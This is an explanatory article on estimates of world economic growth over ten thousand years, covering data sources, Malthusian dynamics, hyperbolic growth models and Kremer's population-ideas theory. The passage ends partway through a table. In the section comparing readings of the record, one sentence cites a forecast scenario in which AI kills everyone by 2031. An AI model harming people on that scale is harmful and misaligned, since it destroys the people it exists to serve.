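# World economic growth over ten thousand years and what it shows about the causes of growth

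## What long-run growth means and how it is described

Long-run economic growth is the change in the output of the whole human economy over centuries and millennia. Economists and historians have estimated world output back to about 10,000 BCE, near the beginnings of farming. By one widely used set of estimates, yearly output has since grown about 46,000-fold, and 99% of the increase came after 1820. Few researchers dispute this broad pattern, but they disagree about what caused it, and so about whether growth is likely to continue at its present pace, slow down or speed up again.

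### Output, population and income per person

The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for a single country (Our World in Data, 2024). "Final" means that the total includes bread but not the flour used to bake it, because the price of the bread already covers the flour.

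Comparisons across centuries and countries must correct for inflation and for differences in the cost of living. *Estimates of World GDP* (DeLong 1998) uses "1990 international dollars", which convert currencies at rates that keep purchasing power constant rather than at market exchange rates. A figure of $400 a year for someone in 10,000 BCE is therefore the value, at 1990 prices, of the food, shelter and tools that person lived on, and does not imply that they used money or markets.

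GWP equals population multiplied by income per person, so its growth rate is approximately the sum of their growth rates. If there are 1% more people and each produces 2% more, output is 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302 times as large, a rise of 3.02%. (The sum is exact if growth compounds continuously, as in the table below.) For 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The United Nations projects population growth of 0.83%, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Income per person would therefore grow by a little under 2.3%.

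The table shows six dates from the series that David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built from earlier estimates of population and income. The levels come from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), and the growth rates and doubling times are calculated from them.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | GWP growth since previous row (% a year) | Part due to population (% a year) | GWP doubling time (years) |
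|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 1,780 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 830 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 220 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 46 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 18 |

Population growth accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in output up to 1820. Since 1950, growth in income per person has contributed more than half. The averages also hide long periods of stagnation and decline. In Roodman's series, GWP does not grow between 200 and 500 CE, and it falls between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death. The early rows are based on little evidence, and the $400 at the start is an assumed subsistence income.

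A single growth rate describes the whole record poorly. Going from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion takes about 15.5 doublings. Over 12,000 years, that averages one doubling about every 780 years, or growth of about 0.09% a year. An economy growing at that rate from 10,000 BCE would have produced about $12 trillion a year by 1 CE, a size the world economy didn't reach until the late 1960s. The fit is just as bad for recent decades, since GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. In a longer series that goes back a million years, growth rates span five orders of magnitude, and *Historical economic growth trends*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that a constant rate is a poor model of the data.

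Doubling times are often easier to picture than percentages. Dividing 70 by the annual growth rate in percent gives the rough doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. The economist Basil Halperin gives 35 years as the current doubling time of world GDP (*Macrohistory in Six Facts*, 2026), but world GDP doubles faster than that. Two percent is the rate of frontier growth, the growth of income per person in the technologically leading countries. World GDP growth also includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries.

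### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so that its doubling time stays fixed. It is superexponential when the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger, so that doublings come faster and faster. One formula covers both cases:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly growth depends on size. With B = 0, growth doesn't depend on size and is exponential at the rate s. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is hyperbolic growth. With B between 0 and 1, growth accelerates less strongly. At B = 0.55, roughly Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, each doubling of output raises the growth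 rate by 46%.

A positive B means that the growth rate depends on the economy's total size, which requires the parts of the economy to affect one another, for instance when one village copies another's inventions. Exponential growth doesn't require this interaction, because two villages that have no contact and each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% taken together. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made this argument in 1960, when they applied the formula to world population.

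The value of B also depends on what y stands for. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world GDP rose roughly with the square of population between 1 CE and 1973. If so, hyperbolic growth in population (B = 1) implies a B of 0.5 for output, since output grows at twice the rate of population and population is proportional to the square root of output. AI Impacts gets a similar result from DeLong's figures, equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

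With any positive B, the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. The time left can be worked out in a few lines. Write g for the current growth rate of y. Because g is proportional to y^B, g itself grows at B times the rate of y, that is, at the rate B × g. Its yearly increase is therefore B × g². The reciprocal, 1/g, then falls by the same amount, B, every year:

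d(1/g)/dt = −(dg/dt)/g² = −B

When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite. It starts from today's value and loses B a year, so

time left = 1 / (B × g)

For B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, the time until output becomes infinite is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The time is finite because each doubling takes only about two-thirds as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, and the endless series adds up to 61. At a constant 3%, every doubling would take 23 years. Growth passes 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, only about six years before output becomes infinite. AI Impacts puts the point of infinite output about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1%, which is what the formula gives for B = 0.5.

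No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so the formula must fail by the singularity date. Von Foerster and colleagues projected infinite population for Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. When that day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette found a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour". In a less technical essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman points out that real inventions take time to spread, so output can't become infinite but could still become enormous.

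Some kinds of superexponential growth have no singularity. Suppose each doubling of the economy adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, say half a percentage point, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor as in the formula above. The logarithm of output then grows exponentially, and output itself grows "doubly exponentially". It eventually overtakes any steady exponential but remains finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses growth of this kind to warn against treating acceleration and singularity as the same thing. This matters for history too, because with a few dozen uncertain data points it is far easier to show that growth sped up than to show which curve it followed.

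### The Malthusian economy

For most of the past ten thousand years, living standards hardly rose, even though output grew a great deal. The standard explanation goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs gains in output, so income per person stays near subsistence.

In an invented example, a village of 100 people lives on $400 per person a year, just enough for births to match deaths. A better plough raises the harvest by 20%, and income per person rises to $480. Parents now have more children and more of the children survive, so the population grows. Because the amount of land stays the same, each extra worker adds less grain than the one before. If 10% more workers produce only 6.6% more grain, income per person falls back to $400 when the village reaches about 173 people, and the population stops growing. Population and output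 are then both 73% higher than before the plough, and income per person is unchanged.

The process also works in reverse. A plague leaves more land for each survivor, so incomes rise. The population then recovers until incomes have fallen again. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state the resulting prediction that before industry, better techniques raised income per person only temporarily and ended in a larger population that was not significantly richer. The table fits this prediction, since population rose about 110-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1500 while income per person rose by a little over half. But this support is weaker than it looks because the low starting income is an assumption. Wage records are better evidence where they exist, and Halperin cites a series in which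 English workers' real wages stagnate from 1250 until the Industrial Revolution.

An economy can grow even when income per person does not. If income per person always returns to the same level, total output grows as fast as population, and population grows as fast as better techniques allow. Growth could therefore have sped up over thousands of years while people stayed just as poor. Whether it did is one of the main points in dispute.

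The Malthusian pattern, in which higher income brought more children, stopped in richer societies after they went through the demographic transition, a fall in death rates followed by a fall in birth rates. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by more than half.

### Four readings of the record

In the continuous-acceleration reading, the growth rate has risen with the size of the human population or economy all along, because more people produce more ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) is the best-known statement of this reading. In the separate-eras reading, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson, history is a series of growth modes such as hunting, farming and industry, each with a different, roughly constant growth rate and a fairly abrupt transition to the next. In the one-time-change reading,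 a long Malthusian period gave way to modern growth once, around the Industrial Revolution. In the steady-growth reading, the main evidence is the last 150 years, in which income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year, and the distant past is a poor guide because the economy worked differently then.

The four can agree on most of the numbers in the table and still support very different expectations about artificial intelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes published forecasts that range from a gain of about 0.12% a year over a decade to a rise in world growth from 2% to 18% a year by 2045. In one scenario, output falls to zero in 2031 because AI has killed everyone. At 18% a year the world economy would double about every four years, while adding 0.12 percentage points to the present trend would leave the doubling time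 at more than thirty years.

If growth has always depended on the number of minds at work, falling birth rates may explain the slower acceleration of recent decades, and machines that can do people's work could remove that limit, a possibility AI Impacts raises. If history moves in eras, a new one could begin with little warning in the earlier growth figures. If there was only one break, around 1800, there is no pattern to extend, so a forecast of another has to rest on what AI can do. If growth is steady, the relevant precedents are electricity, cars and computers, and Halperin notes that American growth stayed on the same 2% trend through each of them.

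## Where estimates of ancient population and output come from

Estimates of early world output combine figures for population and income per person. For most of the past ten thousand years, neither figure comes from a count. The population figures come mainly from a few compilations of the 1960s and 1970s, which later researchers copied and adjusted. The income figures depend heavily on assumptions about subsistence. The table gives the main evidence for each period and what compilers add to it.

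| Period | Observed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–400 BCE | Traces of where people lived and farmed; population densities of more recent hunter-gatherers | World population and its growth in each millennium; income of about $400 a person |
| 400 BCE–1500 CE | Chinese and Roman censuses; wages and prices in parts of medieval Europe | Population of most other places; income in all but a few countries |
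| 1500–1820 | Records of births, deaths, taxes and wages, mostly in Europe | Population of most of Africa and the Americas; little or no income growth outside Western Europe |
| 1820–1950 | Censuses and reconstructed national output in a growing number of countries | Remaining gaps, especially in Africa |
| Since 1950 | Regular censuses and official national accounts in most countries | How to compare prices between countries and how to value new goods |

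### Population before 400 BCE

The figures for the most distant past come from a series going back a million years, which the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Deevey multiplied a guess at population density by the area people lived in. Roodman reports that for 300,000 BCE the density was 0.012 people per square kilometre and the area was 85 million square kilometres, which gives about a million people. Kremer used Deevey's figures for dates before 10,000 BCE. Roodman kept them after finding no clear improvement in newer work. One newer estimate is half a million people, but its stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million.

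For later dates most researchers rely on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones start with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and estimate its range at 68 million square kilometres. They assume that a quarter of this land was habitable and held one person per ten square kilometres, which gives a population of 1.7 million. This density is a tenth of the gorilla's, because meat eaters need far more land than leaf eaters, and it roughly matches densities among Aboriginal Australians. Modern humans later about doubled their territory by spreading to the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved as the last Ice Age ended. McEvedy and Jones therefore more than double the total, to nearly 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. The other estimates they mention for that date range from 1 million to 10 million.

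The atlas's country graphs start only in 400 BCE. For the 9,600 years before that, the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures to "a single speculative paragraph" (Garfinkel 2020, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*). A paragraph in the atlas's closing overview fits that description. It gives mostly growth rates rather than totals, and Kremer's numbers closely follow those rates.

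| Period | Growth according to McEvedy and Jones | Kremer's figures (millions) | Growth in Kremer's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | near 50% | 5 to 7 | 40% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | roughly 100% | 7 to 14 | 100% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | roughly 100% | 14 to 27 | 93% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | roughly 100% | 27 to 50 | 85% |
| 1000–500 BCE | one doubling in 500 years | 50 to 100 | 100% |
| 500 BCE–1 CE | 70% | 100 to 170 | 70% |

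The paragraph cites no evidence for these rates and describes the details as disputable. The atlas has some regional figures for the same millennia elsewhere, but they are just as tidy. Europe's population, for example, goes from 5 million in 2000 BCE to 10 million in 1000 BCE and 20 million in 400 BCE. Six of Kremer's data points between 5000 and 500 BCE therefore rest on a single judgement about how fast early farming populations grew.

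### Population from 400 BCE to 1800

Ancient China and Rome counted their subjects, but the surviving totals are hard to interpret. Historians disagree about whether the Roman censuses covered only adult men or also women and children. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, according to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), from the history blog Book and Sword. Estimates for the Americas in 1492, which rest on archaeological remains and the reports of early travellers, differ by a factor of twenty.

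McEvedy and Jones put world population in 1 CE at 170 million, though they acknowledge that five earlier estimates average close to 300 million. They chose the lower number mainly because their own study of the Roman provinces convinced them that the high figures were wrong. They also argue that 170 million fits better on the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees human population has followed. A population of 300 million in 1 CE would mean no growth over the next thousand years.

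The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has criticised in detail the country tables behind these totals. McEvedy and Jones write that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to go on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they give figures for both going back many centuries. Their estimates for Burma begin in 400 BCE, but the earliest evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783.

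Guinnane calculated the growth rates between their dates to see how they filled such gaps. In many cases they seem to have chosen a round growth rate first and worked out the population from it. Of the 79 countries with figures for both 1500 and 1600, 16% grow by 25% in the atlas. The atlas also contains what Guinnane calls clones. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Errors in independent estimates partly cancel in a world total, but an error in Iran's figure that carries over to Afghanistan's makes the total less accurate.

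Even for well-documented countries, the atlas can be badly wrong. It shows the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but a later reconstruction from births and deaths shows it shrinking by 0.07% a year. Guinnane concludes that historians can do better than the atlas, and for some places already have, but that economists have little reason to do the work if journals accept the old guesses as data.

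### Kremer, HYDE and other users of the atlas

Kremer's series for 10,000 BCE to 1900 comes mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, as do most of the populations before 1500 in the work of Angus Maddison, the economist whose income estimates appear below. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate researchers use to map past land use, also draws on the atlas, though its figures for every province of every country make it look more independent. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) explains that HYDE's populations before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and a third compiler, Massimo Livi-Bacci. The paper puts world population in 10,000 BCE at 4.4 million, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

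*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry's survey of these datasets, traces Livi-Bacci's early figures to the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, who collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. Newberry considers HYDE the best source available, though it is nearly identical to the atlas until the twentieth century. The newest version of HYDE, described in Klein Goldewijk (2025), *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, adds radiocarbon and other archaeological evidence on where and when farming began. Its other main updates also concern land use, not population.

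Because of this copying, agreement between the series is weak evidence that they are right. DeLong, who took his population estimates from Kremer, writes that nearly all the long-run estimates are close together, but that this shows "just that they are the same".

### How much depends on the figure for 1 CE

Kremer's figures for world population are 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Jones (1999) lists the same numbers in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*. On these figures, population grew by 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% a year from then to 1500, so growth sped up. The table uses other figures for 1 CE to show how much a single error can matter.

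| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1–1500 CE (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 255 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 0.043 | 0.023 |

If the population in 1 CE was 231 million, about a third above Kremer's figure of 170 million, the acceleration disappears. If it was 255 million, 1.5 times his figure, growth slows after 1 CE. An error in this figure changes the later growth rate much more than the earlier one because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. The population in 10,000 BCE matters less. With anything from 1 million to 10 million people then, and 170 million in 1 CE, growth in the first period stays between 0.028% and 0.051% a year, below the 0.061% that follows.

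An error of this size is quite possible. The lowest of the five estimates that McEvedy and Jones rejected for 1 CE is 256 million, and HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty for that date at 75%, as Newberry notes. A reader who replied to Garfinkel's essay raised the same problem, although he then defended the view that growth accelerated continuously.

McEvedy and Jones claim less precision than this. They argue that common sense sets upper and lower limits that are often closer together than people expect, because historians know roughly how densely nomads, early farmers and medieval peasants lived. The answer is then usually "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". They note that different authorities agree well for the last thousand years, with estimates of 270 to 280 million for 1000 CE. They find this agreement reassuring but don't treat it as proof. They say they have guessed figures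 without evidence, but "not often".

The modern speed-up in population growth is large enough to survive a very large error in the estimates. If the true population in 1500 was twice Kremer's figure, growth since then would still average about 0.42% a year, against 0.05% before. But the estimates cannot settle whether growth before 1500 was rising or falling, because that depends on differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

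### Maddison's income estimates

Evidence on income is thinner still. Angus Maddison, a British economist, published estimates of average world income for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE and several later dates. The first three are $467, $453 and $566 in 1990 dollars. The economic historians Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden sort his estimates into four grades, which the economist Emanuele Felice describes in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. From best to worst, they are official statistics, historians' reconstructions that use similar methods and a broad range of data, estimates from indirect evidence, and "guess estimates".

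In an earlier version of his work, Maddison had to assume growth rates for whole regions. According to DeLong, he preferred to hold income per person constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820, and to let it grow by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and by 0.2% in Western Europe. Over 320 years, growth of 0.2% a year raises income by about 90%. Western Europe therefore pulls ahead of Asia before industrialisation in such a series because Maddison chose those rates.

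A few countries have real evidence from much earlier. The French series that Roodman uses draws on wages and prices from 1280 onward, including pay records for work on Chartres Cathedral. Researchers at the University of Groningen have added more such estimates since Maddison's death in 2010. Their latest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It includes new estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to the Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

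Comparisons between countries also depend on a benchmark, the set of prices used to convert their incomes into a common unit. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine the biases of using 1990 prices, 2011 prices or a combination of several benchmarks. Because past incomes are projected backward from the benchmark, changing it alters a country's income relative to others in the past as well as the present.

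The newer country figures have not yet produced a better world series for the distant past. When Newberry added up the project's regional figures, the total rose sharply around 1250 and then fell slowly until about 1700, probably because the regions don't cover the whole world. Roodman kept Maddison's own world averages, last revised in 2010, and adjusted them with newer estimates for Western Europe.

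Roodman assumed the $400 starting income and also filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rises and falls with population. This works badly for the Black Death. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell, but incomes probably rose in Europe, the region with the best evidence.

### DeLong's method

DeLong wanted income estimates for dates long before Maddison's first. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. If the link was Malthusian, he could use it in reverse to estimate an ancient population's income per person from how fast it grew.

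DeLong's estimate of income in 1 CE starts from about $340, his figure for a million years ago, when the population hardly grew. He adds $1,165 for each percentage point of annual population growth. In Kremer's estimates, the population grew by about 0.055% a year around 1 CE, which adds $64 and brings income to about $404.

Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits holds for the millennia when it was still subject to them. He also compared DeLong's results with Maddison's later estimates. Maddison has income falling slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, then rising by a quarter by 1500. DeLong's method gives nearly the reverse, with income rising from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years and then only to $512 over the next five hundred. The comparison shows that DeLong's method can't reliably recover the rises and falls of ancient incomes,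 especially when the population growth rates that go into it are guesses. It doesn't show which series is right, since Maddison's early figures are also rough.

### The correction for new goods

DeLong also adjusted for the invention of new goods, which has a large effect on his estimates of modern growth. Standard methods value past output at recent prices and do not account for the many goods that did not exist in the past. DeLong writes that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose every kind of good invented since 1800, even though he would be no poorer by the standard measure.

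Following an argument by the economist William Nordhaus, DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that had not existed in 1800, so the range of goods had grown about fourfold. In some economic models, true output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of different goods. DeLong therefore added an extra fourfold increase in income since 1800, a choice he effectively describes as somewhat arbitrary. He also published the series without it.

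With the correction, income per person rises 34-fold between 1800 and 2000, or 1.8% a year. Without it, income rises 8.5-fold, or 1.1% a year. Because DeLong fixes the value of income in 1990, the correction lowers his estimates for earlier years. Income in 1800 drops from $722 to $195, and all earlier incomes drop in the same proportion, so growth before 1800 does not change.

DeLong's correction makes the break around 1800 look much sharper. World output grows by about 0.6% a year between 1750 and 1800 in both versions, but over the next fifty years it grows by 0.75% a year without the correction and 1.4% with it. Roodman rejects the correction because the quality and variety of goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. Newberry objects that someone who grew up in 1800 would not miss goods they had never known. That is a fair point about happiness, but output is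 supposed to measure what people can buy, so DeLong's complaint about the standard method still stands. However, his correction starts abruptly in 1800, so it cannot help show whether growth changed abruptly then.

### Circularity

DeLong inferred early incomes from slow population growth using a Malthusian rule. That rule keeps the incomes near subsistence, so they are not evidence that the ancient world was Malthusian. Roodman's starting income, $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, is also an assumption. If people then lived on $500, average income fell over the next ten thousand years instead of rising.

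Population estimates can also be circular. In their atlas, McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Ashraf and Galor later used the atlas's populations for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE to test their Malthusian prediction. Guinnane objects that the results of such tests may partly reflect what the compilers already believed about those economies. Maddison preferred the atlas's African figures to earlier ones because they implied a more dynamic history, but he had no independent evidence of that history.

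The estimate of 170 million people in 1 CE matters most to the dispute over acceleration. McEvedy and Jones defended it partly because it fit a rising curve, and using it also makes estimated growth speed up after 1 CE. They suspected that Deevey had read his own estimate for that year, 133 million, off a graph in much the same way.

Output estimates have the same problem. Nearly all the early growth in Roodman's output series is population growth, so a curve fitted to early output is mostly fitted to the atlas's population figures. An independent test needs evidence from outside these tables, such as radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites.

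## The view that larger populations made growth speed up

The case for continuous acceleration rests on a feedback loop. More people produce more ideas, and better ideas raise output. In a Malthusian economy, higher output then supports more people, who produce still more ideas. If the loop works, it explains without any special event why the world grew faster in 1700 than in 5000 BCE, because over a hundred times as many people were alive to invent things. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel's doubts, calls the historical data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with this pattern.

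Kremer turned the loop into a short model and tested it on population figures going back a million years. He also thought it had an advantage over theories in which the economy stagnates and then takes off, because those theories treat the period that produced the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclid's geometry as one of stagnation.

### Why ideas make numbers matter

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, gives the example of a building, where each person has less space as more people share it. Ideas are nonrival, because any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Working out how to smelt iron takes the same effort whether a hundred people or a hundred million use the method.

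If one person in a million has a useful idea each year, a world of 4 million people gets four ideas a year and a world of 400 million gets 400. People in the larger world are no cleverer, but all of them can eventually use all 400 ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* uses a thought experiment to explain the consequence for output. An economy that doubles its workers and factories can duplicate everything it already does, using the same designs, so its output doubles. If its technology also improves, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Land reduces these returns because nobody can duplicate the world's farmland, and much of the later argument depends on the size of that reduction.

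The economist Ester Boserup proposed a different link between population and technology, in which people adopt better techniques when a larger population strains the food supply. Kremer objects that people would then innovate less as they got richer, but income and the pace of innovation have risen together. In his own model, a larger population speeds up innovation simply by having more potential inventors.

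### Kremer's model

The model starts with output:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra output more workers can get from the same land. Because the amount of land is fixed, Kremer sets T equal to 1. Dividing by population gives income per person:

y = A / p^(1−α)

With technology unchanged, more people means less income for each of them.

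The next step is Malthusian. Population grows when income is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ. Putting ȳ in place of y and solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Technology alone now determines how many people there are. The exponent 1−α is land's share of output, for which one-third is a generous estimate. Landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies do some work other than farming. With a share of one-third, population rises with the cube of technology. This is why the plough that raised harvests by 20% in the earlier example let the village grow by 73%, since 1.2³ is about 1.73. In terms of growth rates,

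growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1−α)

The last assumption concerns ideas. If each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many others there are, total invention is proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is research productivity per person. Combining the last two equations gives the result:

growth rate of p = [g / (1−α)] × p

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth (B = 1). If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, growth would be exponential instead. By contrast, biologists expect animal populations that live on fixed resources to grow more slowly as their numbers rise.

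In the model, the population that matters for a place's growth is everyone whose ideas can reach it, however slowly. The model therefore does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium has fewer people, but it can use technologies invented all over the world.

In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to income. Faster population growth then requires somewhat higher income, so income rises slowly as technological progress speeds up. Eventually income is high enough to set off the demographic transition, and population growth falls. The slowdown since 1968 is compatible with the theory, but population growth had already levelled off when Kremer was writing, so he was explaining a known fact rather than predicting it.

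### The regressions of growth on population

Kremer divided the last million years into 37 periods and fitted a straight line relating the growth rate in each period to the population at its start. The line would slope upward from zero if his model was right, and would be flat if technology advanced independently of population.

The slope was 0.524, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.026. Population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The intercept was almost exactly zero. The slope barely changed when he used only the periods since 200 BCE (0.537) or gave longer periods more weight (0.504). It was 1.11 with evenly spaced periods of about 200 years, and he attributes this higher slope to growth speeding up within such long intervals. Three other population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

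The table multiplies the main slope by the population at several dates and compares the result with the growth that followed in Kremer's data.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) | Growth in the data (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.089 | 0.056 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
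| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Kremer's line fits the data well from 1000 CE onward. It fits the early farming millennia poorly in proportional terms, since growth in the data was 13 times the rate the line implies after 5000 BCE and 5 times after 1000 BCE. These misses hardly affect the regression because they amount to a tenth of a percentage point or less. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to early growth. The early figures are too speculative to be much evidence for or against his view. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this close fit comes mostly from recent centuries.

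Random errors in the data should make the relationship harder to find. If a compiler undercounts the population in one year, the data will show a low population followed by fast growth, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Errors that follow a compiler's idea of how population grew are more dangerous. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones pictured population jumping after great inventions and then levelling off, which would also make the relationship harder to find. But McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for 1 CE partly because it fit a rising curve.

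In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel makes the more basic criticism that a regression like this gives a positive result for any series in which growth rose substantially and stayed high. He imagines a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. Population size would still appear to predict growth, even though the growth rate changed only once. Regressions that include the Industrial Revolution therefore can't be used to distinguish a long acceleration from a single break.

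Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, thinks this is overstated. If the true path were a single step, a smooth curve fitted to it would be too high for a long stretch and then too low. Kremer checked for such patterns, with mixed results. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which should be near 2 when successive errors are unrelated, is 1.10 in his main regression and 0.84 in the weighted one. When he allows for breaks in 200 BCE and 1970, it rises to 1.73.

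Kremer also denies that the trend appears only after industrialisation. He points out that population grew faster after 1 CE than before, but this contrast depends heavily on the doubtful population estimate for 1 CE.

### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation, which Kremer adopted in a general form:

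yearly increase in A = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. At φ = 1, a fixed number of people make technology grow at a constant percentage rate, as in the simple model. At φ = 0, they add a constant amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Below zero, the amount they add each year shrinks as technology advances. The exponent ψ is above 1 if people are more inventive in larger groups, as they may be in cities, and below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

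Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate. Under Malthusian conditions A is proportional to p^(1−α), and substituting this in makes the growth rate of population proportional to p^B, where

B = ψ − (1−α) × (1−φ)

Kremer's estimates of B from the population data range from 0.91 to 1.43, though he warns that the data do not allow a precise estimate. To separate φ from ψ, he added evidence from modern economies. When population grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate of ψn/(1−φ). If technology grows 2% a year and population grows 1%, then ψ = 2(1−φ). If B is also 1 and land's share is one-third, then φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

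The general equation also allows for a rival theory in which the growth of technology depends on its existing level but not on population. With ψ = 0 and φ = 4, B is again 1, so the population record alone cannot rule this theory out. But the growth rate of technology would then rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled between the Second World War and the early 1990s, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold. No such acceleration occurred, and Kremer concludes that the number of people must matter.

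Garfinkel objects that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate a key parameter from more recent data. This objection applies most to φ. Coefficient Giving cites an estimate of −2.1 for φ, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made from twentieth-century American data on research spending and productivity. At that value, if the level of technology doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 8.6.

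In a Malthusian world, however, better technology also increases the population. If land's share of output is one-third, doubling technology raises population eightfold, which almost exactly offsets the greater difficulty. If land's share is one-fifth, population rises 32-fold and growth still speeds up. The table shows the resulting values of B when ψ is 1.

| Value of φ | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if it is 1/5 | B if it is 1/10 |
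|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
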